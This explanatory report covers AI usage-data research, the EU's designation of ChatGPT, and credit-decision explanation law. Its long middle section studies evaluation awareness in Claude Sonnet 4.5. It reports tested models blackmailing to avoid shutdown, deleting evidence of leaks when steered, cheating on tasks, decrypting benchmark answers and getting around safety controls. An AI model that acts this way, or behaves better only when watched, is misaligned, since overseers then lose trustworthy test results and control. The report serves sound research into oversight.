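Outsiders can sometimes answer their own questions using what a company publishes. For example, Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) used Economic Index data to study politics and found that people mostly sought information, not recommendations, and sought more of it near elections. But outsiders can only work with the categories the company chooses to release.

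In spring 2026 Anthropic went further and let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies, each using about 250,000 conversations. It believes these are the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only categories and percentages. The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of conversations. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the groups could publish findings inconvenient for the company.

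Anthropic still controlled a good deal. It chose partners it already knew, paid for the analysis and left out its business customers. It also removed or altered some categories that described how people had got around its safeguards. The changes affected less than 5 per cent of the conversations in each study, and Anthropic told the researchers why it made them. Nobody could check Claude's answers against the conversations, which is a harder problem. If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in every one, so a badly worded question can produce an alarming statistic. Anthropic removed one question from the Oxford results because it suspected the wording had misled Claude.

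On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It was the first AI chatbot designated in this way, according to Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. From January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service poses to society, which can include risks to elections and mental well-being, undergo an independent audit every year, and give data to approved researchers who study those risks.

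The EU has already obtained one exposure figure this way. OpenAI calculated that ChatGPT's search function had about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, and did so solely to comply with the law, according to Search Engine Journal. But many conversations with ChatGPT don't involve a web search, and the Commission has not designated the chat function separately, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. They think the chat function might still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If it doesn't, researchers could have trouble getting data on the personal conversations in which flattery is most dangerous.

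A legislature could also require developers to publish regular figures, as it does for test results. A useful report would give the number of weekly users, the share who have certain kinds of sensitive conversation, the share of replies that fall short of the developer's standards, and the error rates of the software that counts them. OpenAI's October 2025 figures show that a company can produce at least some of this. The law would need to set fixed definitions, because OpenAI has warned that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

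### Privacy and trade secrets

The most serious objection to sharing usage data is that people tell chatbots things they would tell almost nobody else. Removing names isn't enough if a conversation mentions an unusual illness and a small town. To protect users, Anthropic releases only categories that contain a minimum number of users and conversations, and its staff check each description first. It also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users from the data and failed, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). They did link one category to a popular open-source software project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially.

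Totals can still reveal information that the system hides. In an example from the appendix, 70 per cent of a category's 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 per cent show medium. The system hides the last group because it is too small, but a reader can work out that one conversation showed high frustration. That is harmless on its own, and Anthropic treats it as a breach only if it helps someone learn about an identifiable person or group.

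Companies can also object that usage data has commercial value. A rival could learn which tasks are growing fastest and build a product for them, and conversations from business customers might expose those customers' unannounced plans. Anthropic kept the right to check the pilot's results for its own confidential information. But a competitor would gain little from knowing what share of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning. Where figures are sensitive, a company could give them to a regulator in confidence and publish a summary, as SB 53 allows for other information. The cost of preparing data safely is a better argument against requiring usage data from small developers, since even Anthropic found its pilot slow and expensive.

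Stronger privacy protection also makes it harder to measure how people respond. To find out whether flattery led someone to leave a job, a researcher has to follow that person after the conversation, and anonymous totals make this impossible. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider its protections if it supported research that tracked people over time. For now, researchers who want to know how chatbots affect people will mostly have to recruit volunteers, as Velez and colleagues did, and ask them.

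## Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tests the model recognised

OpenAI missed GPT-4o's flattery partly because it had no test for it. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for serious misconduct before releasing it in September 2025, and the model did unusually well. But its outputs often included comments that it seemed to be in a test. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". It makes a good result hard to interpret, because the model may behave differently when it doesn't detect a test.

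Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes tests in which the model works for a fictional company and can, for example, blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Earlier Claude models and several rivals had been surprisingly willing to do so. Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action twice in about 52,000 runs. In separate audits, another AI model played out hundreds of scenarios with Sonnet 4.5, whose overall misconduct score was less than half that of its predecessor, Sonnet 4.

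In about 13 per cent of the audit transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 questioned the setup or refused to go along with it. "I think you're testing me," it told a simulated user who kept reversing his political opinions. It made similar remarks unprompted in 16.6 per cent of the scenarios run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared with 3.5 per cent for Sonnet 4. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that also tested the model, could not rule out that the model's low rate of deception was partly due to its recognising the tests.

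Sonnet 4.5 did no better than earlier models when the institute asked it directly whether a situation was a test or real use. It may have become more likely to mention tests or act on what it noticed, without becoming better at spotting them.

### Subtracting "this is a test"

A transcript shows that a model has recognised a test only if the model says so. To find out whether unspoken recognition also affected Sonnet 4.5's behaviour, Anthropic's researchers altered its activations while it ran.

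The researchers first needed to find how the model internally represents "this is a test". One way was to give it two short statements, one saying that the assistant was undergoing testing in a simulated conversation and the other saying that it was simply talking with a user. They recorded the model's activations at the end of each statement and subtracted the second set from the first. What the statements have in common should largely cancel out, leaving a list of numbers, called a direction, that should represent the difference between a test and an ordinary conversation.

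Suppose a model had only three activations, instead of the thousands a real model has at each layer. If they are 5, 2 and 7 for the statement about testing and 1, 2 and 6 for the other statement, subtracting the second set from the first gives a direction of 4, 0 and 1.

The researchers then gave the model a test scenario and subtracted a multiple of the direction from the model's activations at every word or piece of a word. If the three activations at one word were 6, 3 and 4, subtracting half the direction would leave 4, 3 and 3.5. This is a form of steering. Too little steering has no effect and too much makes the model write nonsense, so the researchers chose the strength by trial and error and excluded garbled responses.

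The researchers tried 14 directions. Four came from pairs of contrasting statements, and ten were features, each corresponding to a recognisable concept. One feature, which responded to fake or suspicious content, was among four that had become more active on these tests as training went on.

The main experiment used 100 invented scenarios, known as honeypots, that tempt a model to do something wrong for its own benefit. The researchers also tried two other sets of scenarios.

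| Test | Runs with a remark about testing, before steering | Misconduct before steering | Misconduct after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 5% for most directions, 8–9% at most |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few per cent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Subtracting each direction made the model mention testing less often on the honeypots. But any strong interference might damage a model's good behaviour, so the researchers also subtracted ten features chosen at random. This reduced remarks about testing by less, and the model still showed no misconduct.

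In one honeypot, the model works for a company and has been leaking its techniques to students. Emails show that a coming scan could expose the leak, and that a maintenance window would let the model delete the evidence without a record. Normally Sonnet 4.5 refused without mentioning a test. When the researchers subtracted the direction for testing, it did its routine work and then deleted the files.

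### How far the result goes

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* summarises the change as a rise from 0 per cent to roughly 8 per cent. Those figures match the system card only for the honeypots and the most effective direction.

The system card doesn't support the Google DeepMind team's further claim that the model was "deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass". Anthropic found no evidence that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to fool its testers, though it admits that its search was far from conclusive. It suspects that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles. In the audits, the steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios rather than pursuing aims of its own.

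The experiment is good evidence that recognition caused some of the good behaviour on some tests, but recognition probably didn't cause all of it. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the honeypots and over 40 per cent of the sabotage scenarios. The sabotage comparison is much stronger than the honeypot comparison, which is weak because 8 failures in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 15 per cent. The outside commentator thezvi adds in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model also improved in situations it could easily have met in real use and had no way of identifying as tests.

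The rise might have other explanations. A direction might represent something besides recognition, such as a general tendency towards caution. Steering might also have impaired the model's reasoning, since the model deleted the files without discussing whether it should. The random features are only a partial check on this, because Anthropic matched them in size to the other features but not to the directions that came from pairs of statements. According to Google DeepMind, one of those directions worked best.

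The 8 per cent figure comes from an altered model in scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, so it is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use.

### What a clean result can bound

Even if a model never recognises a test, 100 clean runs show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that it misbehaves in no more than about 3 per cent of runs. If it misbehaves in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no misconduct in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. This limit is roughly 3/*n* unless *n* is very small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

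After 100 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 3 per cent, and after 1,000 as high as 0.3 per cent. In a million real conversations, a rate of 0.3 per cent would mean 3,000 failures.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. About 26,000 of the blackmail-style runs let Sonnet 4.5 reason at length first, and none of those produced a deceptive action, so the formula gives an upper limit of about 0.01 per cent. But the system card for a later model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Willison quotes, describes this set of tests as many similar variants of three core scenarios. If a model responded to every variant of a scenario in the same way, there would in effect be only three tests, and the upper limit would be 63 per cent. Anthropic decided not to publish full results from these tests for Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognised them.

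The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. More than 80 of the 100 honeypot runs included a remark about testing, so they show how Sonnet 4.5 behaves when it suspects a test. Without them, fewer than 20 clean runs remain, and the upper limit rises from 3 per cent to at least 14 per cent, which is higher than the rate the researchers found by steering. Anyone with the transcripts could do this calculation without looking inside the model. But it assumes that the model mentions a test whenever it recognises one, and the deleted files suggest that this isn't always right.

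Very rare misconduct is almost impossible to rule out by testing. Testers would need about three million runs without a flaw to show that a model inserts a security flaw in no more than one of every million pieces of code it writes. Anthropic tested whether Sonnet 4.5 could misbehave selectively when told to. The model had to produce a certain word at least once in a simulated release but never in the 10 per cent of runs that testers would see. It usually failed, and no model succeeded in a simulation of more than 1,000 runs.

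### Evaluation awareness in 2026

Newer models recognise tests more often, though researchers disagree about how much this changes their behaviour. In its June assessment of Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model's internals largely distinguished tests from real use, but that the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. The company had also repeated the steering experiment on another Claude model released after Sonnet 4.5. According to the result quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, steering along one direction moderately increased misconduct, and the other directions had much smaller effects.

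For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic had an AI investigator examine the model's internals during behavioural audits. In 43 per cent of transcripts, the investigator's findings linked the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card gives little or no indication of whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, an official can't tell how much to adjust the test results.

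One small experiment suggests that the adjustment could be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could cheat on. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. The result is tentative because the experiment used a single task and took only a couple of days.

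Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model what the test was for made a large difference, although telling it that it was in a test made no significant difference. A false description of the purpose had the opposite effect to a true one. Hsu and Arnesen suggest that models guess what a test is for and sometimes guess wrong. The line that peralice added also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the two findings may not conflict.

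A model can also mistake real life for a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a new measure of how often a model takes seriously harmful actions after concluding that its situation isn't real. Mythos 5.1 did this much less often than Mythos 5. Evaluation awareness makes such improvements harder to trust, and it was part of a dispute that year over why newer Claude models behaved better.

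According to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. A lab called Neo Research found this in several models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Constantin (2026) names in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes steering experiments on six models whose weights anyone can download. A regulator could run the same experiments on those models without the developer's help, but it would need the company's cooperation for Claude or GPT.

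### Whether tests measure what they claim to

Evaluation awareness is one of several reasons a score may not reflect the quality it is supposed to measure. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) treats a score as the sum of a model's true quality, a systematic bias and random noise. More runs reduce the noise but not the bias. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, its average score will overstate its quality however many times the test is run.

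In their model, how informative a question is depends on its difficulty and its exposure. A question best separates the top models when it is close to the limit of what they can do. If they can all answer it, it gives almost no information about which is better. A question also loses value if it has appeared in training data or developers have prepared for it. At an exposure of 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, it keeps 40 per cent of its value. Scores on a fixed test can therefore keep rising while the test becomes less informative.

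Exposure may also have affected the honeypot results. Anthropic acknowledges that the honeypots closely resemble scenarios it used to train Sonnet 4.5, so the zero result may partly show that the model had learned how to respond to that type of scenario.

Even a test of ability can mislead, because a model may get the right answer without using the skill being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of how well models find obscure information on the web. In some cases Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking a test and decrypted the answers. Answers obtained this way are not evidence that the model is good at searching, and the score alone wouldn't show which answers it had decrypted.

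This creates a problem for disclosure laws, because outsiders can't repeat a company's tests without the details, but publishing the questions helps future models learn them. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes that developers filter details of specific tests out of their training data, though Cam relies largely on intuition and conceptual arguments. Esposito and Zhang would keep current questions secret, publish the procedures and put independent bodies in charge. An auditor bound by confidentiality could then check the questions, which seems better than publishing everything or nothing.

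### What a score would have told a regulator

If a law had required only scores, Anthropic could truthfully have reported misconduct in 0 of 100 honeypots, compared with about 11 for the previous model, and an official would have had good reason to feel reassured. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, but it doesn't specifically require them to report how often a model recognised a test. Anthropic chose to publish that information and the steering results.

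Looking inside the model made the test more informative, but it did not explain any single answer. Researchers have methods for tracing one output through a model, but nobody used them to find out why Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete the files. When Anthropic checked 1,000 honeypot runs by an earlier version of the model, the four features that had grown during training only weakly predicted which runs would go wrong. The official deciding whether to trust the test would have learned a good deal from the experiment, but someone challenging a particular decision, such as the applicant refused housing support, would have learned nothing.

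The case therefore complicates the claim that governments can require test results but not information about a model's internals. A legislature could require a developer to report how often the model mentioned testing, the results with those runs excluded, and what happened when the developer tried to suppress the model's recognition that it was being tested. Anthropic did most of this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, even though nobody fully understood the model.

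Requiring one fixed method would be risky, though. There is no agreed standard for how strongly to steer, and a company that steered too weakly could truthfully report that nothing changed. A regulator would at least need to see the steering directions, strengths and random controls. Google DeepMind's team also warns that it is hard to tell whether a change in behaviour comes from removing the model's recognition of the test or is a side effect of the steering.

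### Realistic tests and monitoring

Developers can also reduce the problem without looking inside the model, by making tests harder to recognise. During the audits of Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had another model reject obviously unrealistic messages. This cut evaluation awareness by about 25 per cent and raised measured misconduct by about 5 per cent.

OpenAI has tested unreleased models on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how researchers take recent conversations, remove identifying details and replay them with the new model. Because the requests came from real users, they contain few signs of a test for the model to notice. This is probably the better way to measure common problems such as flattery, but it is less suited to measuring blackmail or sabotage because few ordinary conversations offer an opportunity for either.

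Monitoring real use avoids artificial scenarios. Before releasing Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used software to check about 10 per cent of the model's actions in staff members' coding work, and found no more concerning behaviour than with earlier models. A year later, its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found the model getting around safety controls in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions checked. But monitoring finds misconduct only after it happens, and only if the monitor can detect it.

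Developers still need steering even with these methods. Google DeepMind expects it to become very difficult to build tests realistic enough to fool future models. Developers also need a way to tell whether a test is realistic, and *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that checking any measure of realism requires data from real use.

OpenAI acknowledges that evidence from real use is less vulnerable to evaluation awareness, but says companies usually can't share users' private conversations with outside evaluators. A regulator could instead have an auditor watch the company replay a random sample of conversations and compare the misconduct rate with the rate in its published tests.

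## Legal duties to give reasons for credit decisions

An American lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant specific reasons, which is what the applicant in the invented housing case wanted. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which Congress extended in 1976, and from Regulation B, which implements the Act. This duty is the strongest counterexample to the claim that governments cannot require reasons for individual outputs. Lenders have had to give such reasons for half a century, often for decisions that a scoring formula made or guided.

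### What American lenders must tell a borrower

According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a lender must give specific reasons, including the principal ones, and they must be factors it actually considered or scored. The lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The same duty applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit.

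But the lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". This duty is therefore narrower than a duty to disclose the model's internals. The applicant learns which inputs counted most against her, but not how the model combined them.

American courts have found two purposes in requiring lenders to explain why they refused credit. The requirement may make lenders less willing to discriminate, and borrowers who know the reasons can improve their credit or correct a mistake.

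A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a decision relies on a credit score from a consumer report. It covers landlords, insurers and employers as well as lenders. The person receives the score and, usually, up to four key factors that lowered it, in order of importance. A lender that discloses these factors must still give its own reasons for refusing the loan, because it may have considered more than the score.

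### The two circulars on complex algorithms

In its 2022 circular, the bureau said that lenders may not use models too complex to yield accurate reasons, and that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. It acknowledged in a footnote that some lenders use post hoc explanations. But these only approximate the model, so the lender must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for some models.

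A lender can choose among many models, so the government can require it to use only those whose credit refusals it can explain accurately. This avoids the difficulty of ordering a company to disclose something nobody knows.

CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), first released in September 2023, covers the sample form that many lenders use for refusals. The form lists common reasons with boxes to tick, and the bureau warned lenders not to tick the nearest box if it was inaccurate. If a lender refuses someone because its model counted her profession against her, giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably break the rules, even if the lender treats her profession as a sign of future income. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops would probably have to name the type of shop, its location or the goods he bought,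 because "purchasing history" would be too vague.

The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day, according to SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The bureau described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" but said it would not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviewed them. The web page for the later circular, CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), now reads "Content has been archived".

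The duty to give reasons still applies. The circulars created no obligations of their own, and most of their content came from the Act, Regulation B and its official commentary. The bureau rewrote parts of Regulation B in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the duty to give reasons.

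Borrowers have lost the bureau's explicit statement that using a complex model doesn't excuse a lender from giving accurate reasons. They have probably also lost much of the bureau's enforcement, because it announced in the withdrawal notice that it was reducing enforcement to what statutes require. State attorneys general and other federal regulators share some of the bureau's powers, and borrowers can sue under the Act themselves. Even without the 2022 circular, a court could reach the same conclusion, since it's hard to see how a lender that doesn't know its reasons could state them accurately.

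From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and let them correct inaccuracies, as Crosman explains in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Seeing all the data makes it easier to find an error, but if the bank used 300 items, a customer would still need the principal reasons to know which of them mattered.

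### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies well beyond credit. Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When such a decision is allowed under a contract or with the person's consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. Under article 15(1)(h), people can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved".

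For years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears in its introductory recitals but not in article 22. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training chapter on EU law, reports that most academics and data protection authorities thought the right existed. *Unlocking the Black Box* (Pavlidis, 2024) cites a 2020 European Parliament study, which found that the GDPR contained too few concrete obligations. The study recommended that companies make their best efforts to tell people which factors had led to an unfavourable decision.

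The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled much of this on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a woman, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), CK was puzzled because her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by giving her neither meaningful information nor adequate reasons why it couldn't. A second court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the CJEU what the company had to do.

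The ruling entitles a person to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula isn't enough. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

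Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its methods were trade secrets. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains that, under the ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to a court or data protection authority. That body can examine the method in confidence, and it weighs the company's interests against the person's to decide how much the person should see. The Court also ruled out national laws, such as Austria's, that generally deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

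A scoring agency can have these duties even when someone else makes the credit decision. In an earlier case about Schufa, a German credit agency, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

CK's case also shows how slow it can be to enforce this right. According to the CJEU's judgment, the Austrian court made its referral in February 2022, three years before the ruling. Few people would go to court for that long over a phone contract. American borrowers don't have to win a case first, because the lender must either send the reasons with the refusal or tell the borrower how to get them. But the lender only has to name factors, and doesn't have to explain how it used them.

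Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring systems. The person affected can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* describes this right as narrower than the GDPR's because the company doesn't have to explain the system's logic. But it can help when a loan officer makes the final decision using a score, which may put the case outside article 22 of the GDPR.

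Under the AI Act as passed in 2024, article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules that define high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 depends on those definitions, so the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim until they apply.

### Finding the reasons in a points scorecard

Even with a model that anyone can read, a lender has to decide which reasons were the principal ones. Suppose a lender adds up points for four facts and approves anyone who reaches 180, and an applicant gets 135.

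| Fact about the applicant | Her points | Average for all applicants | Average for those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missed payment in two years | 40 | 70 | 55 |
| Uses 85% of her card limits | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Eight months in her current job | 15 | 35 | 25 |
| Oldest account is nine years old | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Total | 135 | 190 | 185 |

Regulation B's commentary lets a lender choose its reasons for a denial by comparing the applicant with either all applicants or those who just passed. Suppose that, compared with all applicants, an applicant lost the most points on a missed payment (30) and her time in the job (20). Compared with those who just passed, she lost the most on her card balances (30) and the missed payment (15). If the lender gives two reasons, its letter could accurately list either pair. The second comparison is probably more useful to her because it shows what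 separated her from an approval.

In either case, she can check the reasons against the facts. For example, the missed payment might belong to someone with a similar name. If a clean record is worth 85 points, correcting that mistake would add 45 points and bring her score to exactly 180.

### Shapley values

A scorecard is easy to explain because each fact about the applicant adds or removes the same number of points, whatever the other facts are. In many newer models, the effect of one input depends on the others. Lenders can use Shapley values to divide the result of such a model among its inputs. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 for sharing the gains of a joint project among its members.

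Suppose a model gives an applicant a score of 600 with neither a missed payment nor a high card balance, 580 with only the missed payment, 590 with only the high balance, and 550 with both. The missed payment alone lowers the score by 20 points and the high balance alone lowers it by 10, but together they lower it by 50 points, which is 20 more than the sum of their separate effects.

The contribution of A depends on when it enters the calculation. If A comes first, the score falls from 600 to 580, a change of −20. If B is already there, A lowers the score from 590 to 550, a change of −40. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

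A = (−20 − 40) / 2 = −30

B = (−10 − 30) / 2 = −20

The two values add up to −50, the full difference between 600 and 550. A and B each get half of the extra 20-point loss caused by their combination. This equal split is a convention, but a reasonable one, since neither input would have caused the extra loss alone.

With more inputs, the method averages over every possible order. Thirty inputs have more than a billion combinations, so software usually estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts for a particular type of model. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced the best-known version, SHAP, in 2017.

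A credit model normally needs a value for every input, so the software also has to put something in place of A when it calculates the result "without A". It typically uses values from other applicants, and the choice of applicants can change the answer, as it did for the scorecard. When a scorecard's Shapley values are measured against all applicants, the value for each fact is the applicant's points minus the average points for that fact. The values would be −30 for the missed payment and −20 for the time in the job.

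A borrower could easily misread these numbers. In the two-input example, A has a value of −30, but removing A while B remains would raise the score from 550 to 590, a gain of 40. Shapley values divide up the score she got, but they don't show what score she would get if she changed something.

### What would have had to be different

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, a 2017 paper by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, proposes a kind of explanation that does answer this question. A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to a person's data that would have produced a different decision. If the pass mark in the two-input example is 585, the borrower would have been approved without the missed payment, with a score of 590. Paying off her card alone would have raised her score only to 580.

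For a model with many inputs, a computer searches for an altered application x′ that is as close as possible to the real application x but gets the desired score. It minimises

λ × (score of x′ − desired score)² + distance between x and x′

The first term penalises an altered application for missing the desired score, and the software raises the weight λ until the score is close enough. The distance is the sum of the changes to each input, each divided by how much that input usually varies between people. Without this division, a change of 1,000 dollars in income would count far more than a change of ten years in age.

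A counterfactual explanation tells an applicant what would have to differ in their data for the decision to change. Producing one requires the model's outputs but no account of its internals, so a lender can keep the formula secret. Wachter and colleagues wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or find out what to change. The Court of Justice's suggestion of telling applicants how different data would have affected the result is close to their idea.

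There is usually more than one answer, though. If the pass mark were 575, either paying off the card or having no missed payment would have been enough, and the lender could choose which to mention. The smallest change might also be one the borrower cannot make, such as being five years older. Real changes often affect several inputs at once. A borrower who takes a better-paid job raises her income but resets her time in the job to zero, which may lower her score.

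### Reasons that mislead

As Busuioc and colleagues pointed out, post hoc explanation methods can disagree about the same decision, and a company can choose between them. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that leading methods often disagreed, and that people who build models often resolved these disagreements with ad hoc rules of thumb.

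A dishonest lender could even build a model to fool these explanation methods. SHAP and a similar tool, LIME, feed a model altered applications, many of which don't resemble any real person's. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues trained software to recognise these artificial applications. In one test on German credit data, the model used gender to decide real applications but a harmless factor to decide those it detected as artificial, so the explanations could point to the harmless factor. This resembles a language model that behaves better when it recognises a test, except that the researchers built in the difference on purpose. An auditor could detect this by changing only the gender on realistic applications and comparing the decisions.

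Accurate reasons can also conceal something important. "Eight months in her current job" correctly names a factor in the scorecard, but doesn't explain why short employment lowers the score so much. People who have just changed jobs may default more often, or the factor may partly be a proxy for something else, such as having recently returned to work after having a child. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies that make lending unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Since Regulation B doesn't require lenders to say why a factor counts, a letter can comply without revealing a proxy.

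### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin proposes using models that people can read (*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, 2019). The reasons for a decision then come directly from the calculation that produced it, so there is no separate explanation that could misrepresent that calculation.

Rudin argues that this does not mean giving up accuracy when the data consist of meaningful, well-defined facts, though many people assume it does. Her best-known example, from criminal justice, concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending that can use more than 130 factors. Rudin and her colleagues found that a rule list using only age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate on data from Florida. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with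 two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three.

A readable rule list can still be unfair. This one treats young men differently from young women, which American lenders are not allowed to do. But anyone who reads it can see the difference and object.

In 2018 the scoring company FICO ran a contest in which teams had to explain a black-box model of home-loan repayment. Rudin's team instead entered a readable model and reported that it did about as well as the black boxes. This result is closer to the question lenders face, but it comes from one dataset, and FICO had already turned each loan file into a small set of meaningful variables.

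Other evidence favours complex models. Stefan Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on eight credit datasets in 2015, and several predicted defaults significantly better than logistic regression, the usual method behind scorecards. Rudin could still be right, because logistic regression isn't the best readable model available. She also accepts that good readable models can take more expertise and computation to build. Still, for a lender that decides 200,000 applications a year, even a half-percentage-point gain in accuracy means 1,000 more correct decisions, including loans to some people whom the simpler model would have refused.

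The size of the loss probably varies by lender and kind of data, so it should be measured each time. Rudin suggests a rule that would make this possible by requiring a company that wants to use a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. This would be a form of test-result disclosure. She also proposes a stricter rule that would forbid the black box whenever a readable model does equally well. A regulator could impose either rule without any advance in interpretability.

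### Why this does not work for free text

All these methods depend on a fixed list of inputs that mean something to the applicant. A language model that reads a letter receives a sequence of words and pieces of words instead, and the meaning of each depends on the others.

Suppose an applicant writes, "I have never missed a payment." The software could calculate a Shapley value for each word, but deleting "never" reverses the meaning, and deleting "missed" leaves nonsense that the model would rarely receive in practice. The result might be a large positive number for "never" and a negative one for "missed", and a lender could not give either number as a reason in a refusal letter. A 300-word letter also has too many combinations of words for any computer to try them all.

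Counterfactuals have a similar problem. The smallest edit that reverses a refusal might be changing "flat" to "apartment". That would reveal something worrying about the model, but it wouldn't tell the applicant which of her circumstances had counted against her.

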